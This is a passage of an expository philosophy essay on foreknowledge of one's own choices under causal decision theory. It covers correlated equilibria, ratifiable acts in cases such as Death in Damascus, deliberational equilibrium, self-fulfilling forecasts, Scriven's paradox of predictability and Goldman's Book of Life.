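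Some agreements that would help the players are not equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players could toss a coin to decide which of them cooperates while the other defects. Each would expect 3, more than the 2 they get if both cooperate. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0, and could get 1 by defecting. Since defecting is better whatever the other player does, no suggestion could make cooperation worthwhile.

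Telling a player more can also undo an equilibrium. Suppose an oracle tells Ann that she will yield and get 6. She can infer that Ben will yield, so she would rather dare and get 7. If it tells her that she will yield and get 2, she knows that Ben will dare, and she has no reason to change. The two reports would be equally likely in the first mediator's scheme, and yielding is better than daring on average:

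½ × (6 − 7) + ½ × (2 − 0) = ½

So Ann can foreknow that she will yield, but not that she will yield and get 6. In Chicken, a driver can foreknow both her act and its outcome only if they belong to one of the two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other dares.

Aumann's original definition, from 1974, allowed players to learn more than their own part, and he says that the two definitions are equivalent for practical purposes. *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium* (Bach and Perea 2020) describes them as equivalent ex ante, before the players receive any information. A particular scheme can still fail if players are given extra information. If the first mediator told Ann everything he had told Ben, he could not expect her to follow every suggestion.

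### Players without a mediator

Aumann's main theorem doesn't require a mediator. He supposes that a complete description of the world includes what every player does. If all the players start with the same probabilities over such descriptions, each knows which act he is choosing, and each always maximizes his expected payoff given what he knows, then the probabilities of their acts form a correlated equilibrium. This follows because, whatever a player knows, no other act has a higher expected payoff for him than the one he chooses, and averaging over everything he might know gives the condition for equilibrium.

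Aumann's model includes the players' choices in its description of the world. He argues that the players can still choose whatever they want, because the model takes the point of view of an outside observer who does not know what they will choose. This is a good answer to the charge that the model forces their choices on them, but it does not answer Levi, who denies that a person can predict a choice while still making it. Aumann assumes only that a player knows which act he is choosing, and a player could learn that by choosing.

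Others have disputed how much follows from rationality alone. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that correlated equilibrium does not unavoidably follow from Bayesian rationality in games. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, start from common knowledge that the players are rational and derive a "subjective" form of correlated equilibrium, in which the players may disagree about the probabilities. An agent with foreknowledge is in a simpler position, because the weak requirement uses only her own credences. It therefore applies to Ann whether or not Ben shares hers.

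### Mediators and oracles

A mediator makes suggestions, whereas an oracle reports facts. If Ann dares after the mediator tells her to yield, she disobeys him, but he has said nothing false. A mediator can therefore suggest an act that fails the obedience inequality, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a rational player will ignore him. An oracle cannot truthfully report that a rational player will perform such an act if the report leaves her with the same credences.

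Recommendations also differ from foreknowledge in how mistakes affect them. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) considers a mediator who may err, or whose private recommendations reach the players through a noisy channel. Its equilibria must withstand both deviations by single players and joint plans in which some players gain more than others lose. A player could have good reason to follow a mistaken recommendation, but a mistaken report about her own act does not give her foreknowledge, even if the reported act would be sensible.

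The most important difference is in what would have happened if the player had acted otherwise. The mediator speaks before the players act, so nothing they do can change what he said. Suppose he has told Ann to yield and Ben to dare. If Ann had dared, Ben would still have heard "dare" and both would have got 0, so she does better by yielding and getting 2.

Now suppose that an oracle tells Ben what Ann will do, and Ben then does whatever is best for himself. If Ann yields, Ben dares and she gets 2. If she dares, he yields and she gets 7. Her act causes the oracle's report, and the report affects what Ben does, so CDT counts his response among the results of her choice. If Ann knows all this, she cannot foreknow that she will yield, even though yielding while Ben dares is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

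The oracle has in effect let Ann move first. Game theorists faced a similar problem in games where one player sees the other's move. Ben might plan to dare whatever Ann does, and her best reply to that plan is to yield. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, but Ben's threat is empty, because he would rather yield if Ann did dare. Reinhard Selten excluded such equilibria by requiring the players' plans to be in equilibrium in every part of the game, including parts they expect never to reach. Similarly, when the oracle reports to Ben, Ann must evaluate daring by what Ben would do if he heard that she was going to dare, even if she is certain that he won't hear this.

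## Decisions with one, several or no foreseeable acts

A Nash equilibrium is a prediction that all the players of a game can believe and still carry out. A single agent can check her own acts in a similar way. She supposes that she is certain to perform a particular act and works out which act would then have the highest expected utility. If it is the same act, it meets the weak requirement and is foreseeable.

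Each decision defines a function that takes a prediction of what the agent will do and returns what she would do if she were certain of it. A foreseeable act is a fixed point of this function, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. When acts tie for best, the function returns all of them, and the predicted act only has to be one of them. A decision may have one foreseeable act, several or none.

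With two acts, a and b, the sums are short. Let p be the agent's credence that she will do a, and let Δ(p) be the amount by which a is then better than b:

Δ(p) = U(a) − U(b)

So a is foreseeable if Δ(1) ≥ 0, and b is foreseeable if Δ(0) ≤ 0. As long as a change in her confidence about what she will do does not alter what she takes each act to be evidence for, the values in between lie on a straight line:

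Δ(p) = p · Δ(1) + (1 − p) · Δ(0)

In Newcomb's problem, let a be taking both boxes. Then Δ is $1,000 everywhere on the line, so taking both is the only foreseeable act. When Δ changes sign along the line, there can be two foreseeable acts or none.

### Decisions in which either act is foreseeable

In a case that Gallow calls Cake in Damascus, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Her fairy godmother has predicted which city she will choose and has left a cake there. The traveller is certain that the prediction is correct, and she cares only about the cake, which is worth 1 to her. Then

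U(Aleppo) = C(Aleppo)

U(Damascus) = C(Damascus)

If she is certain that she will go to Aleppo, going there is worth 1 and going to Damascus is worth 0. The same is true with the cities swapped, so each act meets even the strict requirement. Gallow writes that CDT "demands your prediction" in such a case.

The foreseeable acts need not be equally good. Gallow also describes Amelia, who must choose between envelopes a and b. Her fairy godfather put $1 in a if he predicted that she would take a, and $2 in b if he predicted b. He left the other envelope empty, and she is certain that he predicted correctly. Taking a is worth C(a) to her and taking b is worth 2 × C(b), so a is better once she is more than 2/3 confident of taking it. If an oracle tells her that she will take a, she has no reason to switch, because she can infer that b is empty. She may wish that her godfather had predicted b,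 but switching would not change his prediction.

In the Pauper's Problem, an oracle's news makes a second act foreseeable. A prince is about to send a pauper into battle. The pauper can spend his life's savings on armour, which would raise his chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow sets the value of surviving at 11 if the pauper keeps his savings and 10 if he spends them, and the value of dying at 1 if he keeps them and 0 if he spends them.

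If the pauper is going to buy the armour, he will survive in it, which is worth 10. Without it he would probably have died, so not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he is not going to buy it, he will survive anyway and keep his savings, which is worth 11. Buying it would then have cost him his savings and exposed him to a 10 per cent risk of death, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. With p as his credence that he will buy,

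U(buy) = 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

U(not buy) = 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p

Buying is better than not buying if p is more than 1/5, and worse if p is less. The oracle can therefore tell him truthfully that he will buy the armour and survive, or that he will survive without buying it. Before he heard that he would survive, buying was worth 9 and not buying was worth 2 whatever he expected to do, so he could have foreknown only that he would buy.

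These figures depend on Strong Centering, the principle that if he performs an act, what actually happens is what would happen if he performed it. Adam Bales argued in 2016 that different rules for imaging can yield a firm verdict for either act. Gallow replies that the rules Bales uses violate either Strong Centering or Causal Independence, and so lead to bad choices in other cases.

### Decisions in which neither act is foreseeable

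Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the best-known case of this kind, Death in Damascus, in 1978. A traveller must again go to Aleppo or Damascus, but this time Death has predicted her choice and is waiting in the predicted city. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let her be certain that the prediction is correct. Then

U(Aleppo) = C(Damascus)

U(Damascus) = C(Aleppo)

If she is certain that she will go to Aleppo, she is certain that Death is there, so Damascus is better. If she is certain that she will go to Damascus, Aleppo is better for the same reason. An oracle therefore cannot tell her where she will go, even though Death can predict it.

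In Gallow's Choosing the Chances, which has no predictor, an agent must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she wins and loses nothing. Before she learns anything more, flipping the black coin has an expected value of $30 and is her only foreseeable act. Then an oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

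If she is going to flip black, she will lose $90, so white is better. If she is going to flip white, the report concerns the white coin and tells her nothing about how the black one would have landed. Flipping black would then still have been worth $30. With p as her credence that she will flip black,

U(black) = −90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 120p

U(white) = 0

White is better if p is more than 1/4, and black is better if p is less, so she cannot foreknow either act.

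She knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but she does not know that it would land tails whichever coin she flipped. Gallow therefore calls it a fatalistic illusion to think, as many people will, that she should obviously flip white because the coin is going to land tails whatever she does. He suggests imagining a friend who knows which coin she will flip. If it is the black one, the friend sees her lose $90 she could have kept. If it is the white one, the friend sees her turn down a good bet. Either way, the other coin looks better to the friend, although the second judgment rests on an average over the chances, not on knowledge of how the black coin would have landed.

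This can happen even when the two acts are not equally bad. Gallow's Imogen chooses between envelopes i and j. If her godfather predicted i, he put $10 in j and nothing in i. If he predicted j, he put $2 in i and $1 in j. Whichever envelope she is certain of taking, the other holds more, but the difference is $10 if she takes i and only $1 if she takes j.

The table gives Δ for these decisions, where a is the act named first. The figures are in dollars, except for the Damascus cases and the Pauper's Problem, which use the values given above. The last column gives the credence in a at which the two acts tie, Δ(0) / (Δ(0) − Δ(1)).

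| Decision | Δ if certain of the first act | Δ if certain of the second act | Foreseeable acts | Credence at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (both boxes, one box) | +1,000 | +1,000 | Both boxes | None |
| Cake in Damascus (Aleppo, Damascus) | +1 | −1 | Either | 1/2 |
| Amelia (a, b) | +1 | −2 | Either | 2/3 |
| Pauper's Problem (buy, not buy) | +8 | −2 | Either | 1/5 |
| No Difference (Lefty, Righty) | 0 | 0 | Either, by the weak requirement only | Any |
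| Death in Damascus (Aleppo, Damascus) | −1 | +1 | Neither | 1/2 |
| Choosing the Chances (black, white) | −90 | +30 | Neither | 1/4 |
| Imogen (i, j) | −10 | +1 | Neither | 1/11 |

The thresholds also rule out some degrees of confidence short of certainty. An agent who follows CDT and flips the black coin cannot have been more than 25 per cent confident, when she chose, that she would flip it. If she flips the white coin, she cannot have been more than 75 per cent confident that she would.

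### Deliberational equilibrium

Brian Skyrms modelled the choice of where to go for the traveller avoiding Death by letting an agent's credences about her own acts change while she deliberates, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed the idea. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the process as a feedback loop. The agent's confidence in each act is evidence about the state of the world, her opinion about that state determines which act looks better, and which act looks better is evidence about what she will do. She is in a deliberational equilibrium when repeating this process gives her no reason to change her credences.

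Under the rule Huttegger calls "Skyrms' law of motion", the agent becomes more confident of whichever act currently looks better. He states it for an evidentialist, but it works the same way with causal expected utility. Suppose the traveller starts out 70 per cent confident of going to Aleppo and at each step shifts her credence by a quarter of the difference between the two expected utilities.

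| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.0125 |

Her distance from 1/2 halves each time. At 1/2 both cities are worth 1/2 to her, so she has no reason to move. The equilibrium is stable because she would drift back to it if something made her slightly more confident of either city. If she instead shifted her credence by the whole difference each time, she would swing between 0.7 and 0.3 for ever. Skyrms's law avoids this by treating the change as continuous.

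In Cake in Damascus, the same rule moves her credence away from 1/2. If she starts at 0.55, Aleppo looks slightly better, so her credence rises to 0.575, then to about 0.61, and eventually to 1. A credence of exactly 1/2 is an equilibrium here too, but it is unstable because the slightest leaning towards either city grows until she is certain. The pauper's 1/5 and Amelia's 2/3 are unstable for the same reason, whereas the 1/4 in Choosing the Chances and Imogen's 1/11 are stable. An agent who is certain of an act that meets the strict requirement is also in a stable equilibrium. In No Difference, every credence is an equilibrium, and the rule doesn't move her towards any of them.

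Huttegger doubts that an agent should stop deliberating just because her options look equally good. In Skyrms's model of Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist can end up almost sure, but never certain, that she will take one box. She stops there because the correlation between her choice and the million has become just weak enough to make the acts equal in value. Huttegger thinks she should go on reflecting until no correlation remains, and in his model she then becomes certain that she will take both boxes. A causalist avoiding Death has less reason to go on. CDT weights the outcomes by her credence about where Death is. Once she is equally confident of going to each city, her credence that Death is in a given city is 1/2, however strongly her choice still correlates with his location.

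The equilibrium does not determine which city she should visit. Arntzenius thinks that the result of rational deliberation in such a case is the credences themselves. Joyce thinks that she may pick either city, since both are equally good by her final credences. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from merely performing it. In his view, she cannot rationally choose either city and must stay undecided. Some process below the level of her reasoning may then send her to one of them without her having chosen it.

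On all of these accounts, she can go to Aleppo without foreknowing it. If an oracle foresaw how her indecision would end and told her, the other city would look better to her, so she would no longer be undecided.

Adding an option can change this, and Schwarz suggests the option of randomising. Suppose that the traveller can let a fair coin send her to one of the cities, and that Death foresees the toss but not how the coin will land, so he is equally likely to wait in either city. If she is certain that she will toss the coin, tossing it and going straight to either city are each worth 1/2. Tossing the coin meets the weak requirement, and an oracle can tell her that she will do it.

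### Public forecasts that affect what they predict

Economists faced a similar problem with public forecasts. If an election forecast changes how people vote, publishing it may make it wrong. Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that a correct public forecast can still exist. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached the same conclusion in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), with market prices as their main example.

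Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and let f(p) be the share she gets once voters have reacted. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose a candidate's vote share is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when a pollster publishes a forecast of p. A forecast of 40 per cent is wrong, because she then gets 50 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent is also wrong, because she then gets 55 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is correct, because she then gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If voters instead react against the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the correct forecast is again 60 per cent.

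For a single share, the result f(p) must lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast make only small changes in the result, f(p) − p must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once. The theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster has to know how the public would react.

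A single agent's act does not vary continuously. Let p now be a forecaster's stated probability that the traveller will go to Aleppo, and suppose that she adopts it as her credence. Let f(p) be 1 if she then goes to Aleppo and 0 if she goes to Damascus. When Death is waiting, f(p) is 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 for every p above it. At 1/2 she has no preference, but she still goes to one city or the other, so f(1/2) is either 0 or 1. The function therefore jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p. Voters also choose between discrete acts, but because many voters respond to different forecasts, their total changes almost smoothly.

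A function f with a jump can still have fixed points. In the cake case, f(p) is 0 below 1/2 and 1 above it, so forecasts of 0 and 1 both come true. The traveller who is avoiding Death can also still believe a forecast that gives each city a probability of 1/2, despite the jump. This forecast is her deliberational equilibrium, but if she believes it, she does not know where she will go.

### Which foreseeable act the agent foreknows

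When two acts are foreseeable, the weak requirement does not determine which one an oracle will report. The oracle reports whichever act the agent performs, so its report depends on what makes her perform one rather than the other.

In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), David Velleman tries to explain why the future seems open to people while they deliberate. On his account, a deliberating agent may believe any one of several incompatible things about what she will do next, because whichever she believes will come true as a result. Her existing evidence does not oblige her to believe one rather than another. He thinks that people mistake this licence for the absence of any fact about what they will do. The licence is compatible with determinism, since an onlooker who knew enough about her could still predict which belief she would adopt.

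How far this freedom extends for an agent who follows CDT depends on which acts are foreseeable. The traveller looking for cake may conclude that she will go to Aleppo or to Damascus, and she will be right either way. The traveller avoiding Death would be wrong whichever city she concluded she would go to. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can be right only if she concludes that she will take both boxes.

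Velleman thinks people also want to act as they expect to act. CDT can include this wish in the agent's utilities. Suppose doing what she expects is worth an extra w to her. In No Difference, both Lefty and Righty meet the strict requirement if w is positive. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who is certain of going to Aleppo would value Aleppo at w and Damascus at 1. She could therefore foreknow her own death only if she cared about acting as expected at least as much as about staying alive.

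If the oracle speaks before she leans towards either city, its report may cause her to go to Aleppo. She then goes there because of the report, and the oracle gives that report because she goes there. The same loop with Damascus would have been equally consistent, and nothing in her beliefs or desires explains why one loop occurs rather than the other. If she was already 55 per cent confident of Aleppo, her deliberation would have led her there without the report, and that explains what the oracle foresaw.

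The pauper's news about survival also favors one of his acts. Suppose that his credence in buying the armour was b beforehand and that he trusts the stated chances. People who buy armour are nine times as likely to survive, so after hearing that he will survive, his credence that he will buy is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)) = 9b / (1 + 8b)

This is below the threshold of 1/5 only if b was below 1/37, or about 2.7 per cent. CDT now recommends buying the armour unless he was already almost sure he would not buy it. Not buying remains foreseeable, but he is unlikely to reach it by deliberating.

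A further rule of choice could also settle the matter. Schwarz uses "permissive CDT" for the view that an agent may choose any ratifiable act. "Best-equilibrium CDT" allows her to choose only a ratifiable act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that she chooses it. Under this second rule, Amelia takes the envelope with $2, and the pauper, who has heard that he will survive, keeps his savings, since 11 is more than 10.

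Gallow also discusses MaxRat, a rule that he, David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski have defended in different versions. It recommends the act whose advantage over its alternative would look larger to someone who had chosen it. Once chosen, a would look $1 better to Amelia and b would look $2 better, so she should take b. For the pauper, the figures are 8 for buying the armour and 2 for not buying it, so he should buy it, the opposite of what best-equilibrium CDT recommends. If Δ follows a straight line, MaxRat recommends the act that would be better if the agent were 50 per cent confident of each.

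Both rules use credences conditional on each act, which may be undefined once the agent is certain which act she will perform. Gallow points out that Amelia may then get no advice from MaxRat. The rules are therefore more useful for explaining what she would have done without an oracle than for working out how she should respond to one.

The acts that are foreseeable can also change in the middle of a plan. In a case Schwarz calls Two Buttons, an agent decides whether to press a first button and then whether to press a second. A predictor who is certain to be right has wired the buttons in advance. If the predictor foresaw her pressing only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor foresaw anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

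At the outset she can foreknow only that she will press both buttons. If she were certain of pressing only the first, for example, she would do better to press neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer get the $15. An oracle can then tell her that she will leave the second one alone, because she would get $12 whether she pressed it or not. Best-equilibrium CDT now recommends leaving it alone, although at the outset it allowed only the plan of pressing both.

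### Whether advice should depend on self-prediction

Hare and Hedden use "Decision Dependence" for the claim that what a person subjectively ought to do sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. CDT has this consequence in every case in the table where Δ changes sign. Gallow thinks this counts against CDT. He argues that performing an act should not change whether it is permissible. Yet under CDT, a traveller who is 60 per cent confident that she will go to Damascus may go to Aleppo, but she loses that permission once she becomes confident that she will go to Aleppo.

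Joyce answers, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), that an agent should act only on credences that reflect all the relevant evidence she can freely obtain, including her own inclinations. If she is 60 per cent confident that she will go to Damascus, the fact that Aleppo looks better is evidence about what she will do, and she should take it into account before she sets out. CDT's final advice is therefore its advice in equilibrium, where both cities are equally good.

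This seems a good answer for Death in Damascus, where deliberation leads to the same equilibrium from any starting point. It works less well where there are two stable equilibria. If Amelia starts out 80 per cent confident of taking a, she ends up certain of taking a and gets $1, but if she starts out 60 per cent confident, she ends up taking b and gets $2. She has considered all her evidence in both cases, and the difference comes only from her first guess about what she will do. Joyce can say that both choices are rational, but someone who shares Gallow's complaint will not be satisfied with a rule that makes the choice depend on that guess.

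Gallow agrees with the causalist that CDT is right about which city would have been better for the traveller, whichever she chooses. If she is on her way to Aleppo and Death is there, going to Damascus would save her life. He objects to turning these judgments directly into permissions and prohibitions. Fusco goes further and uses decision dependence to defend CDT against Elga's argument about deterministic laws. In her view, decision dependence follows naturally from CDT's formula and the way agents revise their credences.

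Decisions with no foreseeable act may also cost an agent money. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a decision in which CDT appears to lead to exploitable behavior and long-run poverty. One of his cases, also described in his comment under Schwarz's post, has three boxes, A, B and C. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with and left it empty. The next box in the cycle contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. So whichever box she is certain of ending up with, she would rather have the next one.

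Suppose that she takes A and then gets the chance to exchange it for B for $60. Let x be her credence that she will keep A. Then

U(keep A) = 100x − 100

U(exchange A for B) = 100x − 60

Exchanging is better by $40 whatever x is, so under CDT she pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. If she were disposed to keep her first box, the predictor would have foreseen that and left A empty, and she would have ended up with an empty box without paying anything. Schwarz replies that if the predictor cannot foresee how she will resolve her initial indecision, all three predictions are equally likely and she should not exchange. If the predictor can foresee it, he agrees that she has to pay, and he finds the case worrying. Gallow urges caution about treating the case as a refutation of CDT, and argues that causalists need a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one.

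If she is free to pick any box at the first stage, she cannot foreknow which one she will end up with. At the second stage, an oracle can tell her that she will pay for the exchange. She will then expect B to be empty and A to contain a bill for $100, so paying $60 to exchange A for B is better than keeping A and losing $100.

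## Predictions that cannot be truthfully told to the agent

The traveller in Death in Damascus goes to one of two cities, and Death predicts which one. Nobody can truthfully tell her beforehand, because if she believed the news she would go to the other. It is easy to confuse three claims about an act of this kind:

1. It will not happen.
2. Nobody can predict it.
3. The agent cannot know the prediction when she chooses.

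The weak requirement supports only the third. If the woman with the three boxes hears nothing from an oracle, she opens one at random, and two times in three she finds it empty. An oracle can foresee this and tell her neighbour, or write it down and keep it in a sealed envelope until she has opened the box. A report she has not read does not change her credences, so it gives her no reason to open a different box. Reams is right that she cannot foreknow that she will open box 1 and find it empty, but she may still do it, and everyone else may know that she will.

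### The paradox of predictability

Scriven (1965) argued for the second claim in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He imagined a "contrapredictive" agent, who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. Suppose that going left is worth 3 to her, going right is worth 5, and surprising the predictor adds 4. If the predictor announces that she will go right, going right is worth 5 and going left is worth 3 + 4 = 7. If he announces that she will go left, going left is worth 3 and going right is worth 5 + 4 = 9. Either way, she does the opposite of what he predicted. In general, an agent is contrapredictive if surprise is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options.

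Scriven accepted that this alone does not make her unpredictable, because the predictor can keep quiet. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. To show that even a secret prediction must fail, he supposed that the agent knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything that follows from it. Suppose this information correctly implies that she will go right. She can draw the same conclusion, so she knows what the predictor expects and goes left, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all.

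David Lewis, whose version of CDT appears above, found a hidden premise in this argument. He and Jane Richardson pointed out that the predictor and the agent must each do enough calculation to finish (Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*). The amount the predictor needs depends on how much the agent does, and the amount she needs depends on how much he does. To take the simplest example, suppose each has to do at least one step more than the other. If p and a are their numbers of steps, then

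p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1

No two numbers satisfy both conditions. If the predictor finishes and the agent doesn't, she never learns what he predicted and his prediction can be right. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess, but a better predictor might have succeeded.

Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there could be some agent whom he fails to predict. Scriven needs an agent whom no possible predictor could predict. This does not follow, just as it does not follow from everyone having a mother that someone is everyone's mother. If Scriven supposes that the agent may calculate for as long as she likes, then the predictor could do so too, and neither would ever stop unless there is a point at which both can finish.

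They also grant that the agent will defy any prediction she hears. Scriven defended this part of his view with an experiment. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024. Scriven has therefore almost certainly defied at least one announcement that the psychologist would have made. This is good evidence that a person can defy announced predictions, but not that he can defy secret ones.

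Scriven excludes supernatural sources from his proof, such as an oracle that sees the act without having to calculate it. An oracle might be able to tell Scriven's agent what she will do. If she thinks that the oracle would have reported "left" had she gone left, then going left would have surprised nobody and is worth only 3. Going right is worth 5, so under CDT she can foreknow that she will go right. But if she does the opposite of whatever the oracle reports, no report can be true.

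### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, study an agent of this last kind, who may be a person or a machine. A predictor writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. The agent reads it and then chooses the other number. Let P be the number on the slip and A the number she chooses. The prediction is correct only if P = A, but the agent ensures that A = not-P. The predictor would therefore have to satisfy

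P = not-P

which has no solution.

The world in this example is deterministic, so its laws and its state at one time fix everything that happens later. An observer outside it who knows the laws and the initial state can see that the predictor will write 0, say, and that the agent will then choose 1. The observer's prediction is not an event in that world and affects nothing there, whereas what the predictor writes affects the agent's choice. The laws and initial state already fix both the prediction P and the action A, and they may not make the two equal. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven was wrong to say that information about the laws and initial state implies no true prediction. It implies that A is 1, but the predictor cannot write this down for the agent without making it false.

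Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that a predictor inside the world may also have the correct prediction stored in its memory, but it "cannot reveal it without thereby invalidating it". This is the third claim, and it does not support the second. Askell's blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a similar case, in which a machine predicts people's behavior with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob is a rebel who does anything he is told he has a less than 50 per cent chance of doing, and avoids anything he is told has a chance of 50 per cent or more. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob too, and fails only when the researchers show him its prediction.

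Rummens and Cuypers also reject Lewis and Richardson's appeal to limits on calculation. They argue that if the predictor must hand over the slip at a fixed time before the choice, the agent has time to react however fast the predictor calculates. This is true of an agent who reads the slip, but Lewis and Richardson never disputed that case. They objected to Scriven's claim about predictions the agent has to work out for herself.

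Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" agent, who does whatever a prediction says, so that any prediction she hears comes true. Between fatalists and agents who reverse every prediction are agents who reject a prediction only under certain conditions, for example when they learn that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. The woman with the boxes is one of these, because she opens box 1 if told that she will open it and find the money, but not if told that she will open it and find it empty.

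### The Book of Life

In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), Alvin Goldman considers a longer series of predictions. He imagines finding an old library book with his own name as its title, which correctly describes his life up to the present minute. He decides to prove it wrong. He finds the words "He is reading this sentence" in an entry for eighteen minutes later, so he closes the book to make sure that he won't be reading it then.

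Futility Closet's blog post *Future Perfect* (2012) reproduces the passage in which Goldman's plan fails. Goldman gets lost in memories and reopens the book to reread an earlier part, then remembers his plan. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, and it is now 3:21, so he believes he has already won. He looks for the entry to make sure and finds that it is for 3:21.

His failure is consistent with the weak requirement, because he no longer has the foreknowledge when he acts. If he had remembered the right time and cared only about refuting the book, he would have kept it shut at 3:21 and the entry would have been false. In another entry, he reads that at 3:28 he is leaving to see the president of his university. This reminds him of a forgotten 3:30 appointment. He now has a good reason to leave, so he can believe this entry and still make it true.

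A book of this kind can therefore exist, as long as its subject forgets, misunderstands or is content to fulfil each entry he reads. Rummens and Cuypers call it a "quirky exception", since deterministic laws do not ensure that this condition holds. But Goldman needed to show only that such a book is possible, because he was answering philosophers who argued that human acts cannot be determined since nobody could predict them all.

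Botting (2017), in *The Logic of Intending and Predicting*, discusses a machine that Goldman used to show that people are not special in this respect. A bar is about to strike middle C on a piano keyboard. Anyone who wants to predict which key it will strike must sound that key's note. If he sounds middle C, the bar moves and strikes D. If he sounds any other note, the bar stays in place and strikes middle C. Every prediction made this way is false, though a bystander could write down the right answer. Botting objects that a person who knows his note will be wrong is not really predicting anything by sounding it. That seems right, and it makes the machine a good model of the third claim, because the person knows what the bar will do but has no way to announce it.

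Goldman also pointed out that, as with the election forecasts above, a pollster can allow for the effect of his own announcement by publishing a figure that will be true once voters have reacted to it. Someone writing a Book of Life could choose its entries in the same way.

### When every box is empty

In Reams's third scenario, the woman again believes that one of the three boxes holds $100, but all of them are empty. He concludes that she can have no foreknowledge. If the oracle said that she would find the money, it would be wrong. If it said that she would open box 1 and find it empty, she would open box 2 or box 3 instead, since each would be worth $50 to her.

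Reams's conclusion is too strong, because the oracle could tell her either less or more than this. If it tells her only that she will open box 1, each box is still worth $33.33 to her, so she has no reason to open a different one. She knows in advance which box she will open, and she is disappointed to find it empty.

The oracle could instead tell her that she will open box 1 and that all three boxes are empty. If she believes this, every box is worth $0 to her. Opening box 1 meets the weak requirement, though not Reams's strict one. Her indifference depends on how completely she believes the news. Let r be her credence, after the report, that one of the other boxes holds the money, and suppose she thinks each of them equally likely to be the one. Then

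U(open box 1) = 0

U(open box 2) = U(open box 3) = 50r

Any r above zero makes the other boxes better than box 1. If reaching them took $5 worth of effort, she would still open box 1 as long as r was at most 0.1. If she could also leave all the boxes shut, and lifting a lid took any effort, the oracle could truthfully tell her that she would leave them shut.

Reams attributes the problem to the mismatch between the agent's beliefs and reality. While she still expects money in another box, the oracle cannot truthfully tell her that she will open box 1 and find it empty, but the oracle can remove the mismatch by correcting her beliefs. Any box she opens is certain to be empty, and anyone who has looked inside all three can predict this without foreseeing her choice.

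### Three ways to choose a report

Reams also says that foreknowledge can guarantee the best outcome. He is thinking of his first scenario, in which one of the boxes actually holds $100. There, if the woman foreknows both which box she will open and what she will find, she will find the money. But whether she has such foreknowledge depends on how the oracle decides what to tell her. Suppose three oracles each report an act and its outcome, and she believes whatever she hears.

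The first oracle reports what she would have done if she had heard nothing. One time in three, this is to open the box with the money, and she goes ahead and opens it. Two times in three, the oracle names an empty box. She then opens one of the other two, which makes the report false, and half the time she finds the money there. Her chance of getting it is

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

This is twice what it would have been without the oracle. But most of the reports are false, so they do not give her foreknowledge.

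The second oracle also begins with what she would have done unprompted, but speaks only if the report will still be true after she hears it. All its reports are true, and she gets the money every time it speaks. But it speaks only when she was about to find the money anyway, so her chance is still one in three. If she knows how this oracle works and which box she was inclined to open, she can infer from its silence that this box is empty. Switching then raises her overall chance to two in three.

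The third oracle, like Goldman's pollster, looks for an announcement that will be true once the agent has heard it. It cannot truthfully tell her that she will open an empty box, because she would then open another. The only announcement that would be true is that she will open the box with the money, so she is certain to get it.

| Oracle | How often it speaks | How often its reports are true | Her chance of getting the money |
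|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what she would have done unprompted | Always | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Speaks only if that report will survive being heard | 1/3 of the time | Always | 1/3, or 2/3 if she understands its silence |
| Picks an announcement that will come true | Always | Always | 1 |

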